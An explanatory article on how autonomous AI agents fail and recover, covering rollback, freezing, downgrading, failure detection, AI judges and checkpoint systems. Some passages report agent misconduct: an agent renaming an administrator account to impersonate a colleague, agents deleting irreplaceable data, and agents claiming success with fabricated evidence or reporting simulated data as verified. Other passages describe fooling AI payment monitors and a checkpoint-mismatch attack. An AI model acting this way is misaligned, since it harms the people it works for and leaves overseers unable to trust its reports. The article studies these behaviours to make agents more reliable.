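# Rollback, freezing and downgrading as responses to failure in autonomous agents

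## The four responses and what they act on

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, many spacecraft, and programs that use a large language model to repair software or pay bills. All of them sometimes fail partway through a task. The agent, or whatever supervises it, then has four broad options: return to an earlier state and continue from there (rollback), stop and keep everything as it stands (freezing), carry on with less capability or less freedom (downgrading), or hand the work to something else (reallocation). Designers of fault-tolerant computers worked out most of these options decades before language models were used as agents, and the field still uses much of their vocabulary.

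In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a software agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs its tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks and recovery. The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as a payment request. Most of the recovery machinery is also in the harness, which can restore a saved state, withdraw a permission or halt the loop whatever text the model produces next.

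### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company runs an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice, gets one approval from a manager, sends the payment and records it in a ledger file. One day it sends the bank a request to pay a supplier 10,000 dollars, and the request times out.

That timeout has two possible explanations. The request may never have reached the bank, in which case the company still owes the money. Or the bank may have paid, and the confirmation may have been lost on its way back. The agent receives the same error message either way. Engineers call the second case a lost acknowledgment, and it can happen whenever two computers communicate over a network. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, describes it by splitting every tool call into what returns to the agent and what changes in the remote system.

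Resending the request, the obvious reaction, pays the supplier twice if the first payment went through. Sah and colleagues tested this on twelve workflows with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They let each remote change succeed, dropped the confirmation, and had the harness repeat the call up to three times. This produced duplicate effects in 53% of trials, including 35% on a wire-transfer task and 100% on the five workflows where nothing on the receiving side blocked a repeat. Assuming that the first payment went through is no safer, because if it didn't, the ledger shows a payment that the supplier never received.

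### Faults, errors and failures

Everyday speech treats fault, error and failure as near synonyms. Engineers mostly follow the distinctions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) draw in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is the event at which the service departs from what it should deliver. Suppose the bank did pay the invoice, but a dropped connection left it listed as unpaid in the agent's notes. The dropped connection is the fault and the wrong entry is the error, but the payment service has not yet failed. If the agent acts on the entry and pays again, the error becomes a failure and the supplier holds 20,000 dollars. If a clerk corrects the entry first, nobody outside the company notices anything. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never lead to a failure.

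Whether an event is a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Losing the bank's reply is a failure of the network but an external fault for the agent that relied on it. A double payment by the agent is in turn a fault for any accounting software that reads its ledger.

*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, divides recovery into error handling, which removes errors from the system's state, and fault handling, which keeps their cause from acting again. Rollback handles errors by replacing the bad state, but it leaves the cause in place. That is enough after a brief network glitch, but if the payment tool has a bug, the agent will run into it again. Reallocation handles faults by taking the broken component out of service, but it doesn't correct wrong data the component has already passed on. Freezing leaves both the fault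 and the error in place, but it can keep the error from causing a failure. Downgrading may avoid the fault or may only limit the damage the error can do.

Some standards use the words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) presents ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 as defining a fault as the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes before the fault, the reverse of their order in the chain.

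### Finishing a task and ending it safely

Wang and colleagues specify a task by a goal condition, a set of invariants (conditions that must hold throughout), a set of authorised actions, and a budget. For the invoice agent, the goal is that the supplier has its 10,000 dollars and the ledger shows it. One invariant is that total payments never exceed the invoice. The authorised actions include a single payment, because the manager approved one, and the budget includes the days left before the due date.

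Completion means that the goal condition holds at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires that the agent took only authorised actions and broke no invariant. Safe termination does not require the goal to be met, and lets the agent abstain or pass the case to a person if the specification allows it. An agent that pays twice and records one payment may look as if it has completed the task, although it has broken an invariant and exceeded its authority. An agent that stops at the timeout and alerts the manager has not completed the task, but it has done no harm by stopping. Sah and colleagues observe that a benchmark that inspects only final answers can pass the first agent and fail the second.

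An agent can go quiet without having terminated safely. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. It never obtained the code or restored the account's name. A response to failure has to deal with both what the agent has already changed and what it might do next.

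### Three parts of state

The state of a working agent has three parts, and a response can act on some more easily than others. The first is the agent's memory and plan, which include the conversation so far, its notes, its belief that the manager has given approval, and its next planned step. The second is its files and running programs, such as the ledger file, the downloaded invoice and the open connection to the bank. The third is the outside world, which for the invoice agent means the bank's accounts and the manager's inbox, and for a self-driving car means the road, the traffic and the car's own speed.

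Errors seem to start mostly in the agent's memory and plan. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 71 runs, the first thing to go wrong was "task and knowledge state", such as a plan or a belief about the contents of a web page. Only two runs first went wrong in the external environment. No human checked the model's labels, so the count is only some evidence of where errors begin. It also can't be used to estimate how often errors lead to a payment or a sent message, because the runs were sandboxed question-answering and programming tasks in which no action had an external impact.

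A checkpoint is a saved copy of chosen parts of this state, and the recovery boundary separates what it restores from what it leaves alone. A checkpoint of the conversation alone puts only the agent's memory inside the boundary. A snapshot of the whole machine also includes the files and running programs. The company can't include the bank in any snapshot, so a payment is an external effect, a change outside the boundary that stays in place whatever the agent restores.

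### What each response changes

*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis et al.) defines rollback as a return to a saved state that existed before the error was detected. A checkpoint saved after the error but before its detection fits this definition, but restoring it also restores the mistake. Rollback changes the agent's memory and plan, and also its files and programs if the checkpoint includes them. If the invoice agent were rolled back to the moment after the approval, it would have no memory of sending the request, but any money that had left would still be gone.

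Freezing stops the agent's actions and keeps its state until someone or something permits it to continue. It resembles what Avižienis and colleagues call a service shutdown, an intentional halt by an authorised party, but freezing also requires the state to survive the halt. Freezing itself alters none of the three parts, though the outside world keeps changing. While the invoice agent waits, the bank may complete the transfer and the due date gets closer.

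Downgrading means continuing with fewer permissions, less autonomy, a simpler controller or a less capable model. In the older literature, a system in degraded mode still offers some of the services its users need, perhaps slowly or only in emergencies. The invoice agent could keep reading invoices and drafting payments while a clerk sends the payments. Downgrading changes what the agent can do from then on but does not correct false information it already holds, so a false "unpaid" entry remains and may mislead the clerk.

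Reallocation moves a failed component's work, or the resources it used, to another component. Avižienis and colleagues call this reconfiguration, in which a system either switches in a spare component or reassigns tasks among those that still work. For example, a second agent or a person in the accounts department might take over an invoice. The replacement receives whatever memory and files the handover includes. If these omit the unanswered payment request, the replacement sees an approved, unpaid invoice and pays it.

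| Response | What it keeps | What it loses | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The state in the checkpoint | Work and knowledge gained since the checkpoint | The checkpoint predates the error, and repeating the later steps does no harm |
| Freezing | Memory, plan and files as they stand | Time, and the service itself | The system can wait safely, and someone can end the wait |
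| Downgrading | A reduced service | Speed, scope or freedom of action | The reduced mode avoids or contains the fault and still covers the essential work |
| Reallocation | The service, on another component | Spare capacity, and whatever the handover omits | The replacement does not share the fault, and the old component has really stopped |

None of the four responses recovers the 10,000 dollars. That requires a compensating action, such as requesting a refund, which offsets the payment without erasing it. The responses can also be combined. A supervisor may well freeze an agent first, ask the bank what happened, and then choose among the other three.

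### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

On many railways, a semaphore signal shows "clear" with its arm raised and "stop" with its arm level. A cable holds the arm up. If the cable breaks, gravity brings the arm down to "stop" and the next train halts. The signal is fail-safe because its failure leads to a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. Reaching that state requires no power and no diagnosis of the fault.

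An aircraft cannot stop in the air while someone investigates a failure, so its essential controls have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working despite the failure. Designers commonly achieve this through redundancy. Three identical computers perform the same calculation, and a comparison circuit discards a result that disagrees with the other two. After one computer drops out, the circuit can still detect a disagreement between the remaining two, but there is no longer a majority to settle it.

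Usage is looser than these examples suggest. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that recent publications on automated driving widely use such terms without defining them, and that most automotive safety standards don't define them either. Their taxonomy is based on an explicit definition of the safe state and also includes the term fail-degraded. Avižienis and colleagues use fail-safe differently, for a system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm from each is about equal to the benefit of correct service.

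This difference determines which responses are available. Freezing requires a safe state. Without one, the system has to keep the service running by downgrading or reallocation, and it can roll back only if it has time for a restore. The invoice agent is more like the signal than the aircraft, because it can wait for a day or so after the timeout with little harm. But waiting is no longer safe once the due date passes, when the company may owe late fees or the supplier may hold back its next delivery.

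### What a response can cost

The first drawback is lower reliability, meaning a lower chance that the agent goes on to complete its task correctly. Reliability is hard to maintain on long tasks even before anyone intervenes. Wang and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which every step must succeed and each has an independent 99% chance of success. The chance that they all succeed falls below one half at 69 steps. Freezing prevents the agent from finishing, at least for a while, and downgrading may lower its chance of success on the remaining steps.

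Recoverability is how easily the agent or a person can get from the state a response leaves behind back to a correct one. It depends heavily on what has already happened outside the recovery boundary. Sah and colleagues classify tool effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A payment is usually compensatable, while the disclosure of a supplier's bank details to a stranger is irreversible. A small model by Wang and colleagues shows how much recovery can matter over a long run. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If they also have a 25% chance per step of returning to a clean state, about six in ten survive. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real agent.

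Unintended side effects are changes in the world that the task did not call for, such as a second payment. An agent's own report of these is unreliable, so Sah and colleagues count duplicate and missing effects by monitoring the requests and inspecting the resulting state of the services.

An agent that performs well under normal conditions may still recover poorly from failures or cause unwanted side effects. In the same benchmark, the two small models completed 84% of trials when nothing went wrong. Sah and colleagues then reran the successful trials with the same random seed and a lost acknowledgment, and counted a recovery only if the task finished without duplicate or missing effects. Across three recovery methods, 47% of the reruns met that standard. The two models are far weaker than current commercial ones, but commercial models also showed a gap between competence and recovery when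 the researchers tested them.

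## Detecting a failure, and how late it is noticed

Each of the four responses begins when someone or something notices that the task has gone wrong. Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between when an error occurs and when it is flagged. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working from a wrong state and may send payments or messages that no later response can take back. The delay depends largely on the signal the error produces. A rejected payment produces an error message within seconds, but a misread account number may go unnoticed until the supplier complains.

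### Error messages and plausible wrong values

The easiest failure signal to use is an explicit error message from the tool. To measure how much easier, Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, placed a layer of code between six language models and their tools. The layer introduced one fault per task and otherwise left the tools alone. Three kinds of fault came with an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a parameter that appeared to have been renamed. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but the layer altered the result before passing it to the model, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent.

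The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and in 58.8% of trials with an altered value. Even the lower figure flatters them, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the layer had changed nothing. (Some of those reports were justified, since the simulated services produce genuine errors of their own, such as failed logins.)

Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result, but this did not improve detection. The three models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their plans more often but did not recover more often. None of the six models tested is among the strongest current ones, so the exact percentages may differ today. The results suggest that the invoice agent will rarely miss a message such as "payment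 rejected" but will often miss a wrong balance in the usual format.

### Timeouts and heartbeats

Sometimes the sign of a failure is a missing message. With a timeout, the harness sets a limit, say 30 seconds, and raises an alarm if no reply has arrived by then. With a heartbeat, a component sends a short message at regular intervals, and a monitor reports a suspected crash when several in a row are missed.

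Neither method can distinguish a crashed component from a slow one. Suppose a monitor has received no message for 30 seconds. The component may have crashed, or it may be busy or the network congested, in which case a message may still arrive a second later. The monitor has received nothing in either case, so no rule that relies on these messages alone can tell them apart. A known upper limit on how long a working component can take to answer would solve the problem, but ordinary networks do not provide one.

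In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg described what a detector can still achieve under these conditions. Their failure detector keeps a list of processes that it suspects have crashed, and they judge it by its completeness and accuracy. Strong completeness means that every working process eventually and permanently suspects every crashed one. Accuracy limits wrong suspicions, and in its strictest form, no process is suspected before it crashes. Neither property is useful alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

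A timeout provides completeness, because a crashed process stays silent for good, but it can't guarantee accuracy. Chandra and Toueg showed that if most processes keep working, they can reach agreement even with a detector that makes many mistakes, as long as it eventually stops suspecting at least one working process. A detector can improve its accuracy by lengthening its timeout after every suspicion that proves wrong. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the timeout will eventually exceed it and the false suspicions will end.

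A longer timeout also delays detection of a real crash. In the invoice agent's case, the bank may be slow but still complete the transfer. Wang and colleagues stress that silence is not evidence of failure. After a timeout, the agent therefore has reason to ask the bank what happened, but not to pay again.

Heartbeats also detect only crashes. The agent that spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner could have sent every heartbeat on time, because its program was running normally.

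### Broken rules, stalls and loops

Ordinary code can test some of a task's invariants at every step. Before each payment, for example, the harness could add up everything already paid against the invoice and block any payment that would take the total above 10,000 dollars. Such a check takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and stops the action before it has any effect. But it depends on an accurate record of past payments. If the confirmation of the first payment is lost, the agent's own ledger still shows a total of zero, and a second payment passes the check. The same rule would block that payment if it used an up-to-date list of the bank's transactions.

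Writing rules for everything an agent might do wrong is much harder. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, operated computers or analysed biological data. Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. A search for suspicious patterns in the text missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Software agents routinely delete directories, and the command in this run did not show that the directory held the only copy of the experiment.

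Stalls and loops show up only across several steps. A harness can count repeated calls or the steps since the task's state last changed. Counting only identical calls is a poor test. Kraishan found that after a fault, up to 22.2% of trials included at least three consecutive calls to one tool, but the arguments were seldom identical. A looser test, such as counting all calls to the same tool, will raise false alarms, because an agent with forty invoices to read also calls the same tool forty times.

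Another option is to limit how many steps an agent may take to repair a failure. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that among coding agents, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones a median of 12. They recommend a cap once a recovery exceeds the typical successful length, but a cap at the median would also cut off up to half of the recoveries that would have worked.

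### A second model as judge

Many errors break no written rule and cause no loop. An agent that pays the right amount to the wrong supplier may still complete every step in the correct order. To catch such errors, a harness can give the run's log to another language model and ask whether anything is wrong.

Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges on runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The best judge for each type of task identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Several judges came within three steps of it in about half of the runs. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, although the judges erred in opposite directions. On the software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed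 roughly two thirds of the failures.

*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats anomaly detection and root-cause analysis as separate stages. The distinction matters for the choice of response because a supervisor can freeze an agent on an alarm alone, but needs some idea of when the error occurred to roll it back.

These judges were given the whole run. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of each run and asked whether the failure had already become unrecoverable. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the cases, and the median warning before the point of no return was zero steps. It caught 18.2% when given only the task's name, and reached 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. A judge of the invoice agent would likewise need the invoice, the approval and the payment rules as well as the log.

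A judge also needs evidence that the agent did not supply. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Luca Zanolini on AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

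Training can improve a judge. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on human labels and used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. Success on a benchmark of command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The method suits work in a sandbox, where failed attempts do little harm, but not tasks such as paying an invoice, where every attempt would move real money.

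### Checking beliefs against the world

The most direct way to find a false belief is to check the thing it is about. The invoice agent can ask the bank whether a payment with this reference exists. A coding agent can print the name of its working directory.

Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which that second check would have saved most of the work. At step 2, the agent ran a command to enter a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output for success. It then built a whole website in the wrong directory. The error first became visible at step 23, when a version-control command reported that there was no repository there. Checking the current directory at step 3 would have exposed the error twenty steps sooner.

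It is hard to know which beliefs to check, because an agent relies on many at once and nothing marks the false ones. In the same study, unverified assumptions about the task or its environment were the largest single cause of failure, accounting for 30.7% of the decisive errors. Each check requires a call and takes time, and its result can go out of date. The bank may show no payment at ten o'clock and complete a delayed transfer a minute later.

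Some environments do much of this checking automatically. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because their environments gave them less help in finding a fix. The researchers call these contrasts directional because the samples were small. Payments are more like the computer-use tasks, unless the company arranges for the agent to receive the bank's records.

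### How many alarms are real

A detector can catch most faults and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 10 are faulty. A detector that catches 90% of the faults raises 9 real alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 sound steps, it raises about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

That share depends on the proportion of steps that are faulty (p), the proportion of faults the detector catches (c), and the proportion of sound steps it flags (f).

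Share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

When faults are rare, the share of alarms that are real faults depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate. Catching all ten faults would raise that share only from 15% to 17%. Reducing the proportion of sound steps wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% would raise it from 15% to 48%.

These numbers are a strong reason not to use a disruptive automatic response. If every alarm triggered a rollback that discarded an hour of work, the agent would lose about 50 hours to false alarms while catching nine faults. The response breaks even only if acting on a real alarm saves about 5.5 times as much as acting on a false one loses. A status query to the bank easily meets this condition, but suspending all supplier payments for a day may well not.

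False alarms can also damage work that was going well. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared runs from the same starting state with and without a recovery operation. They found that the same operation can rescue one run and disrupt another that would have succeeded.

A quick second check before a disruptive response greatly raises the share of alarms that are real. If the second check also catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about three in four of the remaining alarms are real. The gain depends on that independence, because two detectors that read the same incomplete ledger will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will then add little.

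The base rate of failure also affects how to read published figures. About half of the software runs that Rahman and colleagues gave their judges had failed, and 61% of GPT-5.5's alarms were correct. Their figures imply that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 55% of the correct runs. At the same error rates, only about 14% of its alarms would be correct for an agent that fails in one run out of ten.

### What happened to the evidence in 95 failed runs

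Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs in unusual detail, from the error to its visible result. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions, and seven came from a mixed collection. For each run, a separate instance of the language model Claude read the entire log and filled in a form with 38 fields. The form recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, any evidence against it, who flagged it, and what the agents did in response. Each step named on the form refers to a place in the log, so readers can check it.

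The researchers have no figure for agreement between the model and human annotators, but they could make one outside comparison, with the decisive mistake that people had already marked in every Who&When run. The model placed the start of the failure at the same step in 40 of the 88 runs and within one step in 52. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption on which the agent later acted. The comparison moderately supports the findings on timing, but it does not test the model's assessments of which remedy would have worked.

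In the Who&When runs, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In a 50-step run, that would put the error at about step 9 and the visible failure more than 30 steps later. The most common kind of error, found in 42% of the 95 runs, was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up. For instance, some agents passed a placeholder to a tool instead of a real access key, and the tool then reported success.

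In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the failure became visible, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error first occurred. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

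An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Responses followed in 34 runs, mostly a new plan or another attempt, and none fully removed the wrong state. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the loop came back in a different form.

The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent noticed contradicting evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. The figure of 7 in 68 is therefore not the rate at which agents act on such evidence in general. Zhao and colleagues studied both successful and failed runs and found error signals about equally often in each (74% and 72%). Before the point of no return, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This fits the idea that using the evidence matters more than having it, although the failed runs may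 also have involved harder tasks.

The annotating model also judged what could have helped in each run. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence would have caught 70 of the errors, and rechecking the agent's beliefs against the environment would have caught 41. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with these controls, so the counts are informed guesses.

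A text scan of all 184 Who&When logs, done independently of the annotation, showed that in 26 of the 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One, a content filter at the model's provider had rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinating one. The provider had returned an explicit error, the easiest kind of signal to detect, but the harness made it look like an ordinary wrong answer. A payment harness that wrote "completed" whenever its loop ended would hide failures in the same way.

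### How early coding agents go wrong

Coding agents show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. A language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and settled every label. The labels mark three moments: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached these moments by about steps 7, 12 and 16, respectively. The median run length was 27 steps.

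An agent typically had far fewer steps to repair its mistake than the roughly five suggested by the gap between steps 7 and 12. When the researchers measured the gap within each run, the median was one step, and about 39% of runs had no gap. Much of the difference comes from a minority of runs with very long gaps, including 239 with gaps of more than ten steps.

An agent's reports become less trustworthy after the point of no return. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and fabricated evidence for it. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after that point. A supervisor who relies on progress reports may therefore see the most convincing ones when the task can no longer be saved.

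Rahman and colleagues found that one mistake often leads to more. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Difficult tasks may explain part of the increase, since they produce more errors at every stage. When nothing in the environment had visibly gone wrong, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct, so checking only that step would have missed most failures.

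### What a late alarm leaves to do

Suppose the invoice agent misreads a supplier's new account number and saves it in the company's supplier list. It pays this supplier four times a day, and the supplier complains after ten days. By then, 40 payments have gone to the wrong account.

Freezing the agent prevents the 41st payment but doesn't recover the first 40. A rollback removes the false account number only if the company still has a checkpoint more than ten days old, and it also discards ten days of correct entries. If the company downgrades the agent and has a clerk approve each payment, the clerk may approve the false number because it matches the supplier list. A replacement agent that inherits the list will make the same mistake. If the company had called the supplier to confirm the number before the first payment, it would only have had to correct one entry.

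The figures from Zhao and colleagues show roughly how fast a detector must be for an agent to repair its own mistake. Only 43.9% of their failed runs left three or more steps for a repair, so a monitor that took three steps to raise the alarm would have been too late in most of them. The first visible sign came about ten steps after the decisive error, when only about a fifth of the runs could still have recovered. These limits apply to agents working without outside help. In a sandbox, a supervisor with an older checkpoint might still rescue a run that the agent could not.

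When an action has external effects, whether a check runs before or after the action can matter more than how fast the check is. A judge that takes two minutes to read a log can't stop a payment that has already been sent. The harness can prevent this by holding the payment until the judge has finished, and the delay does the company almost no harm.

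## Rollback of the agent's own state

Suppose the invoice agent runs a script to tidy the company's ledger file, and the script swaps the invoice number and amount columns. No money has moved and no message has gone out. Rollback is best suited to this kind of error because the error is confined to the agent's files and its belief that the ledger is in order, and the harness can copy and restore both.

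### One rollback, step by step

The harness first saves a copy of the state before anything goes wrong. It must do this when nothing is half done, because a copy made while the script was rewriting the ledger would mix old rows with new ones. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent runs commands. The sandbox takes each checkpoint between the end of the agent's action and the language model's next reply.

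The harness then stores the copy. A crash can interrupt this step too, so DeltaBox makes a checkpoint available for restoring only once every part is in place. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), follows a similar rule. A user can set it to save every three turns, for example, and a retry after a crash restores the latest fully saved checkpoint.

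When something fails, the harness, the agent or a person selects a checkpoint. After a crash, the newest one is usually sufficient. Undoing the swapped columns requires a checkpoint from before the script ran, even if the harness has saved several newer ones.

To restore the checkpoint, the harness stops the agent and replaces its current state with the saved one. DeltaBox switches the files back before the restored program runs any command, so the program never works on files that don't match its memory.

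Finally, the agent resumes with the ledger's columns back in order and a conversation history that ends just before it decided to tidy the file. It has to redo any correct entries it made after that point, because the rollback erased those too.

### Three recovery boundaries

Depending on the system, current agent software restores the framework's own records, the project's files, or a whole virtual machine. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 12 systems this way and described five in detail.

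| System | What it saves | When it saves | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (framework) | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Between rounds of steps | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI (framework) | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | By default, when a task finishes | Files and running programs |
| Hermes (project files) | Project files of up to 10 MB each | Before file writes and recognised destructive commands, if the user has switched checkpoints on | Running programs, files elsewhere and most of the conversation |
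| Cline (project files) | All files in the workspace, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs and files elsewhere |
| E2B (virtual machine) | Files, memory and running programs | When the application asks for it | Everything outside the machine |

Restoring the agent with LangGraph or CrewAI alone would leave the ledger's columns swapped. The restored agent would have no memory of the script and no reason to distrust the file. When resuming, LangGraph reruns every step after the checkpoint, including tool calls, while CrewAI skips the tasks that the checkpoint lists as finished.

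Hermes and Cline would recover the ledger if it was in the project folder. Both keep their copies in a shadow Git repository, a version history separate from the project's own. Neither would remove a software package that the script had installed or stop a program it had left running. Hermes also saves only before commands that it recognises as destructive, so it might not save before a script that swaps columns.

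An E2B snapshot covers all of this. The application restores a snapshot by creating a new machine from it, so the failed machine can stay available to examine. However, the developer must have requested the snapshot in advance, and the restored machine lacks any good work that unrelated programs did after the snapshot.

Research on agents has largely neglected rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27 (about 6%) offered any form of rollback. That count combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect in the outside world. The survey does not cover all of the literature, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

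### Snapshots that fit together

A restore can put back every saved item correctly and still do harm if the items come from different moments. Wu, Li and colleagues describe an agent that removes malware from a code repository, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. If a restore brings back the files from before the clean-up but leaves the agent's memory of the scan, the agent may release the infected code as verified. The researchers carried out this attack on Hermes, which can restore files from any checkpoint it still holds but can undo only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline allows the same kind of mismatch because users can restore either the files or the task history alone.

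When agents exchange messages, rolling back one can force another to roll back too. Suppose one agent reads invoices, another keeps the ledger, and each saves checkpoints on its own schedule. The reader fails at 10:40 and returns to its checkpoint from 10:20. It had sent the ledger agent a figure at 10:25, but the restored reader has no record of this and may send a different one. The ledger agent therefore has to return to a state from before 10:25. Its 10:30 checkpoint contains the figure, so it goes back to the one from 10:10.

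But at 10:15 the ledger agent had asked the reader a question, and the reader's 10:20 checkpoint contains that question, so the reader has to go back again, to 10:00. If it had sent another figure at 10:05, the ledger agent's 10:10 checkpoint can't be used either. Engineers call this the domino effect. A single failure can send both agents back to the start of the job, even though both saved checkpoints throughout.

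Coordinated checkpoints prevent a rollback from restoring agents to inconsistent states. A snapshot of several agents is consistent if every message it shows as received also appears as sent. It should also include messages still in transit, or a restore will lose them. The simplest method is to pause all the agents, let the outstanding messages arrive and save everything together.

In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method that doesn't require pausing every process. One process saves its state, then sends a marker to the others before any further messages. When a process receives its first marker, it immediately saves its own state and sends its own markers. It also saves any message that arrives after it saves its state but before the sender's marker, because that message was in transit. The method requires messages between two processes to arrive in the order they were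 sent.

Rolling back a single agent can require the same care, because its conversation, its files and each of its subagents can change independently. Wu, Li and colleagues therefore treat each of these as a separate process in a model based on Chandy and Lamport's work.

### What a snapshot costs

Saving the whole machine after every step would close most of these gaps, but it takes time and storage. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes existing methods as falling at two extremes. Some restore only the chat history, which misses what the agent did to the operating system. Others make a full checkpoint after every turn, which restores the state correctly but uses too many resources.

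Crab, a checkpointing system, watches what each turn changes in the operating system and saves only as much as recovery needs. More than 75% of turns changed nothing that mattered for recovery. In tests on command-line and code-repair tasks, recovery was correct in 100% of cases with Crab, compared with 8% from the chat history alone. Crab reduced the volume of checkpoint data by up to 87%, and total running time stayed within 1.9% of a run without faults. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a specification of how saving and resuming should behave, reports that Crab gives a restored agent stored responses so that it does not repeat completed actions.

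Dong and colleagues measured the delays in agents that repair code by trying many alternatives and therefore roll back constantly. E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 425 to restore one. A simpler method, which copied the files and repeated every earlier action to rebuild the rest, took 14.2 seconds per restore, only 4% of it spent copying. DeltaBox saved a checkpoint in 10.83 milliseconds, entirely while the agent was already waiting for the model, and restored one in an average of 1.86 milliseconds.

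DeltaBox is fast because little changes from one step to the next. In these tests, an average step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty one on top for later changes, so a rollback only switches layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program, which shares all unchanged memory with the live one. *Planarian* (2026) also combines a process checkpoint with a file-system snapshot, and is designed to keep saving only the changes even after a restore.

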